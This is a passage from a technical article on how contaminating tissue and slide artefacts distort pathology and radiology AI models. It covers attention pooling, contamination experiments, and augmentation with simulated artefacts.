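# Training medical imaging models to ignore contamination and artefacts

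## How foreign material gets into medical images and into a model's answer

Medical imaging models are programs, nearly always neural networks, that take an image such as a chest radiograph, a photograph of a skin lesion or a scanned pathology slide and return a diagnosis or a measurement. Most of these images contain some foreign material, meaning anything other than the patient anatomy or tissue under examination. An artefact is a technical defect or object in the image, such as a fold, an air bubble or a pen mark. A contaminant, which pathologists often call a floater, is tissue on a slide that came from another patient or another body site. Radiologists and pathologists learn to discount foreign material, but a model does so only if its training led it to. Otherwise, a small fragment of another patient's bladder tissue can change the model's diagnosis.

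### Where the material comes from

The foreign material in radiographs is mostly breathing tubes, chest drains, monitoring wires, and the lettering that radiographers place at the edge of the film. Skin photographs show body hair, rulers, and the ink surgeons use to mark a lesion before cutting it out. Many of these objects are in the picture because a clinician already suspected a disease or was treating one.

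Artefacts in pathology images come more from how the slides are handled. *GrandQC* (Weng, Seper and colleagues, 2024), a paper on software that finds defects in digitised slides, reports artefacts in virtually all of them. Folds arise when a technician cuts the tissue, bubbles when the cover glass goes on, and blur when the section is too thick or the scanner focuses badly. Pen marks and dust mostly remain because nobody cleaned the glass before scanning. Weng and colleagues put the affected area at 2–10% of the slide in The Cancer Genome Atlas, the public tumour collection on which much pathology research relies.

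Tissue from one patient can contaminate another patient's slide because specimens share tools or liquids at almost every step of preparation. Staff dissect the tissue at the grossing bench, place it in small cassettes, run the cassettes through a processor that replaces water with wax, and embed the tissue in a wax block. A technician then shaves thin sections off the block, floats them on a warm water bath, lifts them onto glass and passes the glass through a series of staining baths. The National Society for Histotechnology's *Preventing Floaters* (2020) points to forceps that staff fail to clean between specimens. In *Tissue Contamination during Transportation of Formalin-Fixed, Paraffin-Embedded Blocks*, Carll, Fuja and colleagues (2022) put cassettes of crumbly donor tissue and spongy recipient tissue in the same formalin containers, sent them through a pneumatic tube, and found contamination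 at a rate of 14.9%. The conditions were artificial, but the team also found tumour fragments in ordinary processor waste.

It is less clear which bath contaminates the most slides. Layfield, Witt and colleagues (2011), in *Extraneous Tissue*, attribute about 60% of floaters to the water bath. Platt, Sommer and colleagues (2009), in *Tissue floaters and contaminants in the histology laboratory*, found only one tissue fragment in 13 water baths (195 litres in all) but many in the staining baths, and 8% of the blank slides they sent through the stainer picked up tissue. Layfield and colleagues may have inferred that the water bath was the source because 46 of their 77 floaters, also 60%, appeared in only one section. But a fragment that appears in one section and not in the block could equally have come from the stainer. Cahill and Pearson (2012), in *Measurement of stainer bath contamination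 and evaluation of common mitigation strategies*, provide support for this explanation. They examined stainers from 69 laboratories, found none that were clean, and recovered tissue from an average of 2.34% of blank slides. Cahill and Pearson both worked for Ventana Medical Systems, which makes staining equipment, so they had a commercial interest in the answer.

Contamination inside the block is harder to recognise than a floater. Patient Safety Solutions' *Stunning Lab Vulnerability* (2022) explains that such a fragment often recurs in section after section and doesn't look out of place as a floater does.

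### How often it happens

In a study from Northwestern University, Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023) inserted foreign tissue into the input of four trained models. Their paper, *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, reports that contaminants occur on up to 3% of slides and measure 1 mm² on average. Of these contaminants, 12.7% appear to be tumour and 0.4% carry a high risk of causing misdiagnosis. Their hospital produces a million slides a year, of which they calculate that 30,000 are contaminated and 120 carry a high risk of causing misdiagnosis.

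They credit the size to Layfield and colleagues. The other numbers come from a 1994 College of American Pathologists survey of 275 laboratories, which Gephardt and Zarbo (1996) reported in *Extraneous tissue in surgical pathology*. The survey had two arms, and the familiar figures mix results from both.

| | Prospective arm | Retrospective arm |
|---|---|---|
| Slides reviewed | 321,757 | 57,083 |
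| Slides with extraneous tissue | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Extraneous tissue that was tumour | 12.7% | 6.0% |
| Severe diagnostic difficulty | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The 3% is the retrospective rate, while the 12.7% and the 0.4% are prospective. If the last row gives shares of contaminated slides, as Irmakci and colleagues also assume, a million slides would include about 26 severe cases using the prospective figures or 29 using the retrospective ones, so the estimate of 120 is roughly four times too high. The survey also measured diagnostic difficulty, which is not quite the same as risk of misdiagnosis, because a pathologist who struggles with a fragment has at least noticed it.

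Later counts vary widely. Layfield and colleagues found 65 floaters in the quality records of 521,661 slides, about 0.01%, but 12 in 1,000 slides (1.2%) that they examined for the purpose. Lamothe, Peric and colleagues (2023), in *Erroneous Patient Tissue Contaminants in 1574 Surgical Pathology Slides*, found benign contaminants of reasonable size on 3.3% of slides. Burke, McCaffrey and Mackle (2009), in *Contamination of histology biopsy specimen*, cite published rates from 0 to 8.8%. Much of this variation probably reflects how hard people looked. The American Society of Cytopathology gives the same explanation for the gap between the two arms of the 1994 survey, since the retrospective readers were searching specifically for floaters.

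DNA testing detects some tissue contamination that visual examination misses. In a study of about 13,000 prostate biopsies, summarised by Patient Safety Solutions, Pfeifer and Liu found unnoticed tissue from another person in 0.67% of specimens. The mean rate across practice settings was 1.69%.

Contamination is routine. A pathologist who reads 80 to 100 slides a day can expect two or three contaminated ones, according to Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, ‘mistakes can happen’*. Harm seems to be rare. Irmakci and colleagues cite a review of 276 legal claims against pathologists for misdiagnosis, of which one involved a floater. But pathologists learn early in their training to recognise misplaced tissue, so their record is not evidence that a model would make as few errors.

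### How a whole-slide model reaches its answer

A whole-slide image is a complete digitised slide, too large for a network to process at once. Software first separates tissue from bare glass, then cuts the tissue into small squares called patches. Foreign material can get in at this stage. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) shows that, on slides with thick marker ink, a common thresholding method keeps the ink and drops ordinary tissue.

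The remaining patches form a bag with one label for the whole slide, and nobody marks which patches show the disease. *GCE-MIL* (2026) reports that a bag holds hundreds to tens of thousands of patches. Training on such bags is called multiple-instance learning.

A pretrained network, the encoder, converts each patch i into a feature vector hᵢ, a list of perhaps one or two thousand numbers that summarise its appearance. The model must then combine the vectors into one. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average with learned weights, and *ReaMIL* (2026) describes this as the standard strategy since. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) still relies on it to compare encoders. A small network gives each patch a score,

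sᵢ = wᵀ tanh(V hᵢ),

where training sets the values of the vector w and the matrix V. (A common variant, which the Northwestern models use, multiplies the tanh term by a second learned term that acts as a gate.) The scores become attention weights, the weights produce a pooled vector z, and a classifier g turns z into the answer:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

z = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

ŷ = g(z)

Ilse and colleagues made the weights sum to one so that pooled vectors would be on the same scale whatever the size of the bag, whether a biopsy of 200 patches or a surgical section of 20,000. As a result, giving more weight to one patch leaves less for the others. Jeffery Goldstein, who led the Northwestern study, calls this arrangement "zero sum".

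Suppose that foreign patches join a bag. The encoder and the scoring network treat every patch separately, so the patient's own vectors and scores stay exactly as they were. (Some newer designs let patches influence one another, and there even this fails.) Only the denominator grows. Write A for the attention share of the foreign patches, the fraction of the total weight that they receive. Every patient patch then keeps 1 − A of its former weight, and the pooled vector becomes

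z′ = (1 − A)p + Aq,

where p is the pooled vector of the patient's tissue alone and q is that of the foreign tissue alone.

A, the foreign patches' share of the weight, depends on the size of the section and on how the patches score. At the magnification Irmakci and colleagues used for placenta, a patch is about 0.27 mm across, so a 1 mm² fragment fills about 14 patches. If the fragment is added to a section of 2,000 patches and all patches score equally, it receives 14/2,014 of the weight, or 0.7%. If the foreign patches score 3 points above the rest, each weighs about 20 times as much (e³ ≈ 20) and their share rises to 12%. On a small biopsy of 100 patches, the same fragment receives 12% with equal scores and 74% with the 3-point advantage.

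Real attention is much less even than this. In one randomly selected slide, *AHDMIL* (2025) found over 99% of the weight on the top 10% of patches. If the same held for the 2,000-patch section, about 200 patches would hold nearly all the weight. Adding 14 foreign patches that scored as high as those 200 would give the foreign patches about 6.5% of the weight, roughly nine times their share under even attention.

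The effect of a given share on the diagnosis depends on q. The simplest classifier is a linear one that calls cancer when its output is above zero. If the patient's tissue alone gives −1 and the foreign tissue alone would give +4, the mixture gives −1 + 5A, so the diagnosis flips once A passes 20%, even though the patient's patches haven't changed. If the signs are reversed, the classifier misses a real cancer in the same way.

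Nothing in the ordinary training procedure directly prevents this. *GCE-MIL* notes that training optimises the attention weights only for classification accuracy, although people later read them as evidence. If no training slide contains bladder tissue, no training error lowers the score of a bladder patch. The usual formal assumption behind multiple-instance learning, that a bag is positive if at least one of its patches is positive, does not help either. A floater from another patient's cancer satisfies this rule, because the rule does not specify whose tissue the positive patch must come from.

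### Unseen material and learned clues

Foreign material can mislead a model for two reasons, and they call for different remedies.

One reason a model can mishandle foreign material is that the material was absent from training. The scoring network and the classifier return a number for any feature vector, but training determines their behaviour only near the vectors it included. For other vectors, the output may be harmless or badly wrong, and it is hard to tell which in advance. Irmakci and colleagues give an example from their own hospital, which puts placental membranes and umbilical cord in separate blocks. A model trained there on membranes would have no cord in its training data, so its response at a hospital that combines the two would be unpredictable. Weng and colleagues add that such failures often come without warning, since most models must choose among preset classes and cannot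 answer "unknown".

The other is that the material was present in training and was correlated with the diagnosis. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of diseased and healthy images, and a mark appears on 40% of the diseased ones and 5% of the healthy ones. Eight out of nine marked images then show disease, and a model that uses the mark makes fewer training errors than one that does not. Irmakci and colleagues mention models that classified chest radiographs as COVID-19 pneumonia from hospital-specific markings rather than from the lungs. Chest tubes and surgical skin ink can serve as clues in the same way.

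The natural remedy for material the model has not seen is to add it to training images without changing their diagnoses. More exposure alone does not help if the model has already learned to use the material as a clue to the disease. Training then has to break the association, for instance by making the material equally common in images with and without the disease. Adding unseen artefacts mostly to positive images can even create a new clue.

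Ordinary testing tends to miss both faults, because a test set from the same hospital lacks the unseen material and contains the same misleading association. The same kind of material can cause either fault, depending on the training data. Prostate biopsies used to go through the rectum and now more often go through the skin, so older slides are more likely to contain scraps of bowel and newer ones scraps of skin. For a model trained only on the older slides, skin is unseen material. If the archive spans both periods and cancer was more common in one of them, a model could learn to use bowel or skin as a clue to the diagnosis.

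### What it means to ignore something

Data augmentation means making extra training examples by altering existing ones in ways that should not change the correct answer. A developer might rotate a patch, shift its colours or add a bubble, and keep the original label. If x is an image with label y and t is a random alteration, the model trains on both (x, y) and (t(x), y).

The aim is invariance. Let f be the model, X the patches of the patient's tissue and C a set of foreign patches. The model ignores C if

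f(X ∪ C) = f(X),

that is, if the prediction stays the same when foreign material is added and the patient's tissue is not covered. With attention pooling the equality can rarely be exact. The exponential function is never zero, so every foreign patch receives some weight, and in practice one asks that the diagnosis stay the same or the output move by less than a set tolerance. The model must also be accurate to begin with. One that calls every slide benign is perfectly invariant and of no use.

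It matters whether the foreign material or artefact covers diagnostic information. Irmakci and colleagues appended foreign patches to the bag and left the patient's patches untouched, so all the diagnostic information was still there. A fold across the only focus of tumour destroys information, and the right response may be to ask for another slide. Tubes in radiographs and hairs on skin fall somewhere between these cases, since they nearly always hide a little of what lies behind them.

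Augmentation is also weaker than invariance. It lowers the average error over the alterations the developer included, whereas the equation above can cover any C, including tissue and debris absent from the training set. A model might satisfy the equation when C is bladder tissue but not when it is colon tissue.

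## Measuring how much a trained model relies on foreign material

Before trying to fix a model, it helps to know how far it falls short of f(X ∪ C) = f(X). Two tests can measure this without changing the model. An insertion test adds foreign material to an image that lacks it and compares the model's outputs with and without the material. A removal test takes away foreign material already in an image and makes the same comparison.

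Insertion gives the tester more control, because they choose the material and the amount and know that nothing else has changed. Removal tests reliance on natural contamination, meaning material already present when the image was captured. But the tester has to find that material first, and may remove something else with it.

### Artefacts in single patches

*Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues, 2021) and *Stress Testing Pathology Models with Generated Artifacts* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) added computer-generated artefacts to individual patches. Between them, according to Irmakci and colleagues, they imitated blur, threads, folds, marker ink and crushed tissue. Models misclassified more patches as the artefacts became more severe.

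These errors are hard to interpret because a thick fold or pen stroke hides cells, and that alone may make a model fail. Tests on single patches also leave out the pooling step.

### Foreign tissue in whole slides

The Northwestern experiment avoids both problems because it adds foreign tissue to a whole slide without covering any of the patient's tissue. Northwestern University describes it as the first study of how tissue contamination affects machine-learning models. The team trained four models on slides from their own hospital.

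| Task | Cases (training and testing) | Performance before contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Detect decidual arteriopathy, a disease of the mother's blood vessels in the placental membranes | 2,336 placentas | Balanced accuracy 0.74 |
| Estimate gestational age from the placenta | 846 placentas | Mean error 1.66 weeks |
| Sort placental slides into three kinds of lesion or none | 833 placentas | Accuracy 0.89 |
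| Detect cancer in prostate needle biopsies | 2,602 tissue blocks from 647 patients | Accuracy 0.923 |

The encoders were general-purpose networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Training adjusted only the attention network and the classifier.

For contaminants, the team took one slide from each of nine sources: a low-grade bladder tumour, loose blood that had arrived with a placenta, a colon biopsy with an adenoma (a benign growth), fallopian tube, placenta, enlarged but non-cancerous prostate, skin with a mole, small bowel, and umbilical cord. They cut each slide into patches at the magnification of the model under test and ran the patches through the same encoder. They then appended the feature vectors of randomly chosen patches to the patient's. A dose of 10% means 10 foreign patches for every 100 patient patches.

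These models ignore where a patch lies, so the appended patches act like a fragment on bare glass beside the patient's tissue. They differ slightly from a real floater, which is stained with the slide it lands on, whereas the appended patches have the staining of their own slide. The encoder may respond to that difference as well as to the tissue. A useful control is to append the same number of patches from another patient's healthy tissue of the same organ. If the output changes about as much, the type of tissue is not the main problem.

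With 1% prostate tissue, the arteriopathy model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on diseased and on healthy cases, so that guessing scores 0.5) fell from 0.74 to 0.69, and with 10% it fell almost to chance. Small bowel, fallopian tube and bladder caused false positives, while blood, umbilical cord and prostate caused false negatives, so the model was not treating all unfamiliar tissue as disease. It scored each foreign tissue on a scale it had learned from placental membranes, and the scores were more or less arbitrary.

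The lesion model was specifically vulnerable to blood, which it could mistake for intervillous thrombus, a clot within the placenta and one of the model's categories. Pathologists distinguish a true clot from loose blood by its layers, called lines of Zahn, but the model apparently did not. Before contamination, it wrongly identified thrombi on 4 slides. This rose to an average of 26.5 slides with 20% blood and 64.2 with 70%. Most of the new errors were on slides of normal placentas. The abstract calls these errors false negatives, but the results section describes false positives. Bladder, fallopian tube, prostate, small bowel and cord had only minor effects on this model.

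Balanced accuracy barely showed the problem, falling from 0.894 to 0.891 at the 20% dose. It averages the success rates of the four categories, so a drop in one lowers the average by only a quarter as much. The added blood may also have led the model to correctly classify some thrombi it had previously missed, which would raise the average.

A summary statistic also understates the damage to the gestational-age model. With 30% bladder tissue, the mean error reached 6.87 weeks, but R², a measure of how closely estimated and true ages rise together, only fell from 0.75 to 0.72. The bladder tissue lowered nearly every estimate by a similar amount. A constant shift doesn't change a correlation, so a model can be off by seven weeks on every placenta and still rank them well by age. It is safer to report how far each slide's output moves and how many diagnoses change in each direction.

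The size of the gestational-age error at lower doses is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. The results section of the 2023 preprint gives 2.37 weeks with 5% bladder tissue and 3.36 weeks with 10%, but its abstract gives 2.371 weeks with 10%. The abstract that Irmakci and colleagues published in *Modern Pathology* in March 2024 also gives 2.371 weeks with 10%. Under either set of figures, bladder tissue adds at least five days to the average error.

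The prostate model's main fault was false positives. It wrongly found cancer in 20 of 314 benign cases before contamination, in about 51 with 10% bladder tissue, and in about 197 when there was as much bladder as prostate tissue. Colon and fallopian tube tissue caused smaller errors.

### How far the results generalise

Some of these doses are larger than a typical floater. An average floater covers about 14 placental patches, which is a 1% dose on a section of 1,400 patches. Prostate patches are smaller, about 0.12 mm across, so the same floater covers about 72 of them, a 10% dose on a biopsy of 720 patches. Errors were detectable at a 1% dose in every model except the one for placental lesions.

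Ordinary laboratory practice can produce much larger doses than any floater. Irmakci and colleagues note that staff often submit loose blood with placental tissue, and that blood can easily make up a third of the material on the slide, a dose of 50%. Hospitals that put umbilical cord in the same block as the membranes usually include about equal amounts of the two. At that dose, the cord slightly reduced the arteriopathy model's accuracy. Blood is therefore a practical problem for the lesion model at many hospitals, even when the forceps and staining baths are clean.

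The more serious limitation is that each tissue came from a single slide. The published margins of error, such as 51 ± 2.7, reflect only the variation between repeated draws of patches from the same slide, not the variation between patients. The bladder slide was also from a tumour, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of bladder tissue from the effect of tumour, which matters because the model under test is a cancer detector. Tumour cannot be the whole explanation, because normal fallopian tube also caused some errors.

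Irmakci and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and argue that it supports their case because it makes the models' behaviour unpredictable. This argument is a reasonable defence of the claim that contamination can cause errors, but much weaker support for ranking tissues by risk. Their suggestion that bladder and prostate are generally high-risk contaminants is based on one slide of each.

Some evidence suggests that the same thing happens outside the laboratory. Irmakci and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Liu and colleagues in which one floater in a set of 80 slides made a model report metastatic breast cancer. They also cite a 2021 pancreatic cancer model by Naito and colleagues. Its only false positive among 34 test slides came from a scrap of stomach that the biopsy needle had picked up on its way to the pancreas. Two cases are too few to show how often such errors occur.

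### Attention share and par

A diagnosis can survive contamination even when the model gives a lot of weight to the wrong tissue. To detect this, Irmakci and colleagues also measured the attention share of the foreign patches and compared it with par, the share those patches would receive if every patch counted equally. With n patient patches and m foreign ones,

par = m / (n + m).

If there are 20 foreign patches for every 100 patient patches, par is 20/120, or 16.7%. (It is not 20%, because the foreign patches are themselves part of the bag.) A share of 16.7% means that the average foreign patch receives as much attention as the average patient patch. If the average foreign patch receives r times as much, the share is

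A = rm / (rm + n).

The gestational-age model gave the average prostate patch twice as much attention as the average placental patch. At a 20% dose, or 20 prostate patches for every 100 placental patches, prostate tissue therefore received 40/140, or 28.6%, of the total attention.

Every model gave some attention to every contaminant, and several contaminants received more than par. In one prostate biopsy with 10% bladder tissue, where par is 9.1%, three of the four patches that received the most attention were bladder.

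The team then added only the 10 bladder patches that received the most attention to every benign prostate case. The model classified 306 of 316 cases (97%) as cancer, though the preprint gives 314 benign cases elsewhere. Irmakci and colleagues put the area of the 10 patches at 0.033 mm². The patch size and magnification in their methods imply about 0.14 mm², which is still only a seventh of the area of an average floater.

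The 97% figure describes a worst case, because the team chose these 10 patches using the model's own attention weights. They compare their method with adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image on purpose to fool a model, and say theirs needs no access to the model. This is true only of the random patches. A real floater is a random piece of tissue and will usually do less harm. Still, all 10 patches showed unremarkable low-grade bladder tumour, so a pathologist would have no obvious way to tell whether a floater contained patches like them.

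High attention did not always cause errors. Umbilical cord was among the tissues that received the most attention from the gestational-age model, but it hardly affected the estimates. The pooling formula explains how this can happen. If the classifier g is linear, adding foreign tissue changes its output by

g(z′) − g(p) = A(g(q) − g(p)).

Here g(q) is the output for the foreign tissue alone and g(p) is the output for the patient's tissue alone. If cord patches alone give a gestational age close to the placenta's, even a large share has little effect on the estimate. A small share can still change a diagnosis that was near the decision boundary. In one slide that the team examined in detail, 10% bladder tissue changed a correct negative near the boundary into a false positive for arteriopathy.

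Attention share therefore cannot replace measuring the output. It shows how exposed a model is to foreign tissue, including tissue that did no harm on the test slides. Par is a reference point, not a target, because a model that ignored foreign tissue would have a share close to zero. A model just below par still weights a piece of bladder almost like ordinary placenta.

Irmakci and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a prostate model that attends to bladder tissue has failed to encode the biology of the disease, because prostate cancer does not arise in the bladder. This seems right as a description, but it is not surprising in a model trained on slides of a single organ. They argue more persuasively that pathologists who use these models will mostly look at maps of the attention weights, and that a map highlighting a stray piece of tissue will make them doubt the model even when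 its diagnosis is correct.

### Removing what is already there

In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026), Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues ran a removal test on CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph-node slides. The task is to find breast cancer that has spread. They used CLAM, an attention-based multiple-instance model, and gave it 4,000 patches from each of 244 slides. For each slide, they used three versions of the model with different random seeds, none of which had been trained on that slide.

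CLAM's own method for separating tissue from glass had failed to exclude some scanner marks, which are technical markings outside the tissue. A reviewer who did not know which slide each region came from identified 40 such marks on 27 of the slides. To test the marks' influence, the team used a second network that estimates how much of each patch is tissue, empty background or artefact. They deleted every patch with more than 50% background and ran the unchanged CLAM model on the remaining patches.

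The diagnosis changed in at least one of the three versions for 4 of the 27 marked slides, but only one of those slides changed in more than one version. For the other three slides, the model's reliance on the deleted patches depended partly on the random seed, so testing a single training run could easily miss it.

The exception was a slide called tumor_008, in which the deleted patches had dominated the result.

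| tumor_008 | |
|---|---|
| Mostly-background patches as a share of the bag (par) | 19.5% |
| Their share of attention | 94.9% |
| Their share of the classifier's output | 96.4% |
| Tumour probability with these patches | 0.959 |
| Tumour probability without them | 0.153 |

The background patches received 4.9 times as much attention as they would have if attention were spread evenly over all patches. The other patches received the remaining 5.1%, so the average background patch received about 77 times as much attention as the average other patch. The third row of the table also takes account of how strongly each patch pushes towards or away from a tumour diagnosis. If u is the direction in feature space that separates tumour from normal, patch i contributes aᵢ(u · hᵢ) to the decision, and the background patches account for 96.4% of the sum of the absolute values of these contributions.

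The slide contained tumour, and all three versions of the model were right before the background patches were deleted and wrong afterwards. A model that detects cancer mainly from nearly empty glass may be right for a bad reason, so accuracy alone doesn't justify keeping those patches.

The test shows that the diagnosis depended on the deleted patches, but as Parreño Centeno and colleagues acknowledge, it does not establish that the scanner mark was responsible. The team deleted every patch that was mostly background, about 780 in this slide, and only some of them contained the scanner mark. A patch with 51% background can also be nearly half tissue, so the deletion may have removed some real tumour at the edge of the section. The method also did not reliably target the marks. Of the 36 marks that the reviewer was most confident about, the second network classed 21 mainly as background and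 15 mainly as artefact, and a patch classed mainly as artefact could have stayed in the bag.

In another slide, tumor_049, mostly-background patches made up 45.5% of the bag but received 97.5% of the attention. Deleting them cut the tumour probability from 0.928 to 0.084 and reversed the diagnosis in all three versions. This slide cannot be one of the 27 with a recognised scanner mark, because tumor_008 was the only one of those whose diagnosis changed in more than one version. The same pattern can therefore occur where the reviewer found no mark, so something else about mostly-background patches, perhaps the faint edge of the tissue or the glass itself, can attract nearly all the attention.

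Neither slide is typical. Parreño Centeno and colleagues singled out tumor_008 because its probability changed the most of any marked slide, and tumor_049 came from a group they selected after seeing that two versions of their pipeline disagreed about it. Deleting the background patches left the diagnosis unchanged for most of the marked slides.

A more precise experiment would delete only the patches that contain the scanner mark, and compare this with deleting the same number of unmarked background patches. It could also add the marked patches to slides without a mark. If the tumour probability rose on those slides too, and adding plain background patches did not raise it, there would be much stronger evidence that the model relies on the mark.

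### Newer encoders

It is unclear how far the Northwestern results apply to current models. The Northwestern models used encoders trained on ordinary photographs, while many newer systems use pathology foundation models, which are large encoders trained on a great many pathology patches, mostly without diagnostic labels. A brief search found no repeat of the contamination test on models with these encoders, although one may exist.

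The closest work tests other kinds of robustness. *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 foundation models on 16 datasets. It measures how much changes to an image's contrast, colour saturation and other properties shift an encoder's output, and how much pixel noise designed to cause errors lowers accuracy. It uses single patches so that the pooling step does not influence the comparison. That makes sense for comparing encoders, but the benchmark therefore cannot measure what happens when pooling divides attention between foreign patches and the patient's.

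*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) includes predictions for whole slides and reports weaknesses in all 20 foundation models it covers, but the variation it describes comes from laboratory procedures and scanners, not from other people's tissue.

There are arguments both ways about what a repeat would find. An encoder trained on many organs should represent bladder and prostate more distinctly, which would make it easier for the attention network to learn to ignore bladder, provided the training slides include some. But a better encoder might also represent cancers from different organs as similar, so a floater from a bladder tumour could look even more like the disease the model is trained to detect.

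The experiment would require little computation. The encoder does not need retraining, and a laboratory that has kept the feature vectors of its slides only has to add some from another organ and rerun the much smaller attention network and classifier. Using 10 or 20 slides of each contaminant, from different patients and with different diagnoses, would also address the main weakness of the original study.

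## Training on images with simulated artefacts

The insertion tests above add foreign material to the input of a trained model. Data augmentation can add it during training. If an inserted artefact shifts the model's prediction towards a different diagnosis, the training error rises, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce that error.

### Leaving natural artefacts in

A simpler option is to keep images with natural artefacts in the training set instead of discarding them. In *The Effect of Quality Control on Accuracy of Digital Pathology Image Analysis*, Wright, Dunn and colleagues (2021) examined how such choices affect accuracy, before today's large pathology encoders existed.

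Parreño Centeno and colleagues tried the option on frozen sections of lung, with the task of telling squamous-cell carcinoma from normal tissue. Their strictest training set excluded every patch in which their detection network found any artefact. Three looser sets allowed artefact to cover up to 1% of a patch, up to 5%, or any amount. Each set had 18,183 patches from the same patients in the same proportions, so differences in results could not come from the amount of data or the choice of patients.

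On test patches without artefacts, mean accuracy was 0.874 with strict exclusion, 0.892 with either the 1% or the 5% limit, and 0.880 with no limit. On a second test set that allowed artefacts, all four averages were between 0.809 and 0.819. Training on natural artefacts therefore made little difference to accuracy. But the test covered only ten patients, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The team had also developed the detection network on wax-embedded tissue, so the network may have sorted frozen sections less reliably.

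In natural data, some types of artefact will be rare, and some may be correlated with a diagnosis. Simulation lets the developer control how often each type appears and whether it is correlated with a diagnosis. It also provides the same image with and without the artefact, which natural data almost never does.

### Where the artefacts come from

A developer can cut artefacts out of real images, draw them with a program, or have a generative model paint them.

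PathQCAug, the augmentation method of Parreño Centeno and colleagues, uses cut-outs of real artefacts, including pen marks, folds, dust, pigment, blurred areas and floaters. An expert had outlined these by hand on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Software split the outlined areas into connected pieces, dropped those that covered less than 1% or more than 60% of their source image, and kept the first 5,000 of the rest in file order. This makes the selection easy to reproduce, but the sample is not random, so some hospitals or tissues may be over-represented.

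Drawing artefacts purely at random can over-represent the common types. Jurgas, Wodzinski and colleagues (2024) used pasted artefacts to train detectors in *Improving Quality Control of Whole Slide Images by Explicit Artifact Augmentation*. One of their three collections had 1,469 tissue folds and 50 marker annotations, so a random draw from it would produce about 29 folds for every marker. Choosing the type first and then an example of that type avoids this imbalance.

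Cut-outs have realistic colour and texture, and they work well for opaque objects such as dust or thick pen. They are less suitable for blur, because a blurred cut-out contains another patient's tissue out of focus, whereas a badly focused scanner would blur the cells already in the image. Translucent ink causes a similar problem because the other patient's tissue shows through it.

Drawn artefacts are better in these cases. A program can imitate poor focus by replacing each pixel in a region with a weighted average of its neighbours, and Jurgas and colleagues note that blur is relatively easy to generate this way. It can imitate ink by darkening the tissue already in the picture. Drawn artefacts are easy to produce in large numbers, and their outlines are known exactly. But a drawn bubble or thread may look nothing like a real one, so a model can learn to ignore the drawn version without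 learning to ignore the real one.

Generative models may be able to simulate artefacts that are both varied and realistic. In *Artifact Removal in Histopathology Images*, Dahan, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2022) trained a CycleGAN, which has one network that turns affected patches into clean ones and another that does the reverse, and which does not need matching before-and-after pictures. They used 6,556 patches from 28 slides, with seven types of artefact. They wanted to remove artefacts, but the reverse network adds them and could in principle supply training images.

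Adding an artefact is less well defined than removing one, because many different affected patches correspond to the same clean patch. An ordinary CycleGAN must still recover the original artefact from the cleaned patch, and Dahan and colleagues argue that this encourages the cleaning network to leave traces of the artefact behind. One of their remedies is to input the name of the artefact type to the network that adds artefacts. A developer generating training images would need a similar input anyway, to specify a bubble rather than a fold.

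Dahan and colleagues report trouble with opaque pen marks and with rare artefacts such as filaments. Pen marks should be less of a problem for augmentation, because adding a mark does not require guessing what lies under it, but a shortage of filament examples makes filaments difficult both to add and to remove. Their system also processed patches shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels, which loses much of the detail in cells.

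A more serious concern is that a generative network redraws the whole patch, so it may change the shape of the nuclei while adding a bubble. The original diagnosis may then be wrong for the altered image. Pasting a cut-out artefact changes only the pixels inside the mask. A compromise would be to generate the artefact and then copy only the affected region onto the original image.

### From cut-out to training image

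A mask records which pixels of a cut-out belong to the artefact. If the outline is too loose, a rim of the donor's tissue or glass comes along with it. Parreño Centeno and colleagues used hand-drawn outlines that a pathologist and a histologist had reviewed. Their detection network would have been a poor substitute. On new slides, its outlines for artefacts had an average Dice score of only 0.41 to 0.46. The Dice score measures the overlap between a predicted region P and a reference region R,

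Dice = 2|P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|),

and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

The developer then chooses each artefact's size. Jurgas and colleagues rescale each artefact so that it keeps its physical dimensions when it moves between slides. In one of their collections, a pixel represents between 0.174 and 2.294 micrometres, so a speck of dust 100 pixels wide could measure 17 micrometres on one slide and 229 on another. Some random variation is also useful. PathQCAug multiplies the width and height by the same random factor between 0.6 and 1.6, rotates each piece by a random angle and flips half of them.

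PathQCAug places each piece of artefact at random. Jurgas and colleagues choose the position according to the type of artefact, which is more realistic because marker usually sits near the edge of a slide, while dust lands anywhere. However, random placement prevents the model from relying on position to recognise the artefact.

The difficulty of the training depends on how many images contain added artefacts and how much of each image they cover. PathQCAug alters half of the training images. For each one, it picks a target between 5% and 35% of the area and adds pieces of artefact until it reaches the target or has made 60 attempts. Coverage averaged 21.3% in the altered images, or about 11% across all the training images. A single piece could cover at most about a third of the target, which is roughly 12% of the image for the largest target. The model therefore trained on many images with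 several medium-sized artefacts, but on none with a single inserted fold across half the image.

Finally, the program blends the artefact into the image. If x is the original image, a the artefact after resizing and rotation, and α its mask, the new image is

x̃ = (1 − α) ⊙ x + α ⊙ a,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Inside the artefact α is 1 and the artefact replaces the tissue. Outside it α is 0 and nothing changes. PathQCAug blurs the mask with a radius of 1.5 pixels so that α falls gradually from 1 to 0 at the boundary, which avoids a hard edge.

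This formula treats the artefact as opaque. Light that passes through both ink and tissue is dimmed by each, so a more accurate formula for ink would multiply the fractions of light that the two let through. If the ink lets through 60% of red light and the tissue 50%, the picture should show 30%.

The altered image keeps its original label and is added to the training data. PathQCAug draws new artefacts each time, so a model rarely trains on the same altered image twice.

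### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that minimise the average loss ℓ, a measure of how far the prediction f_θ(x) is from the correct label y. With insertions, the objective becomes

L(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ (1 − π) ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + π E_t ℓ(f_θ(t(x)), y) ].

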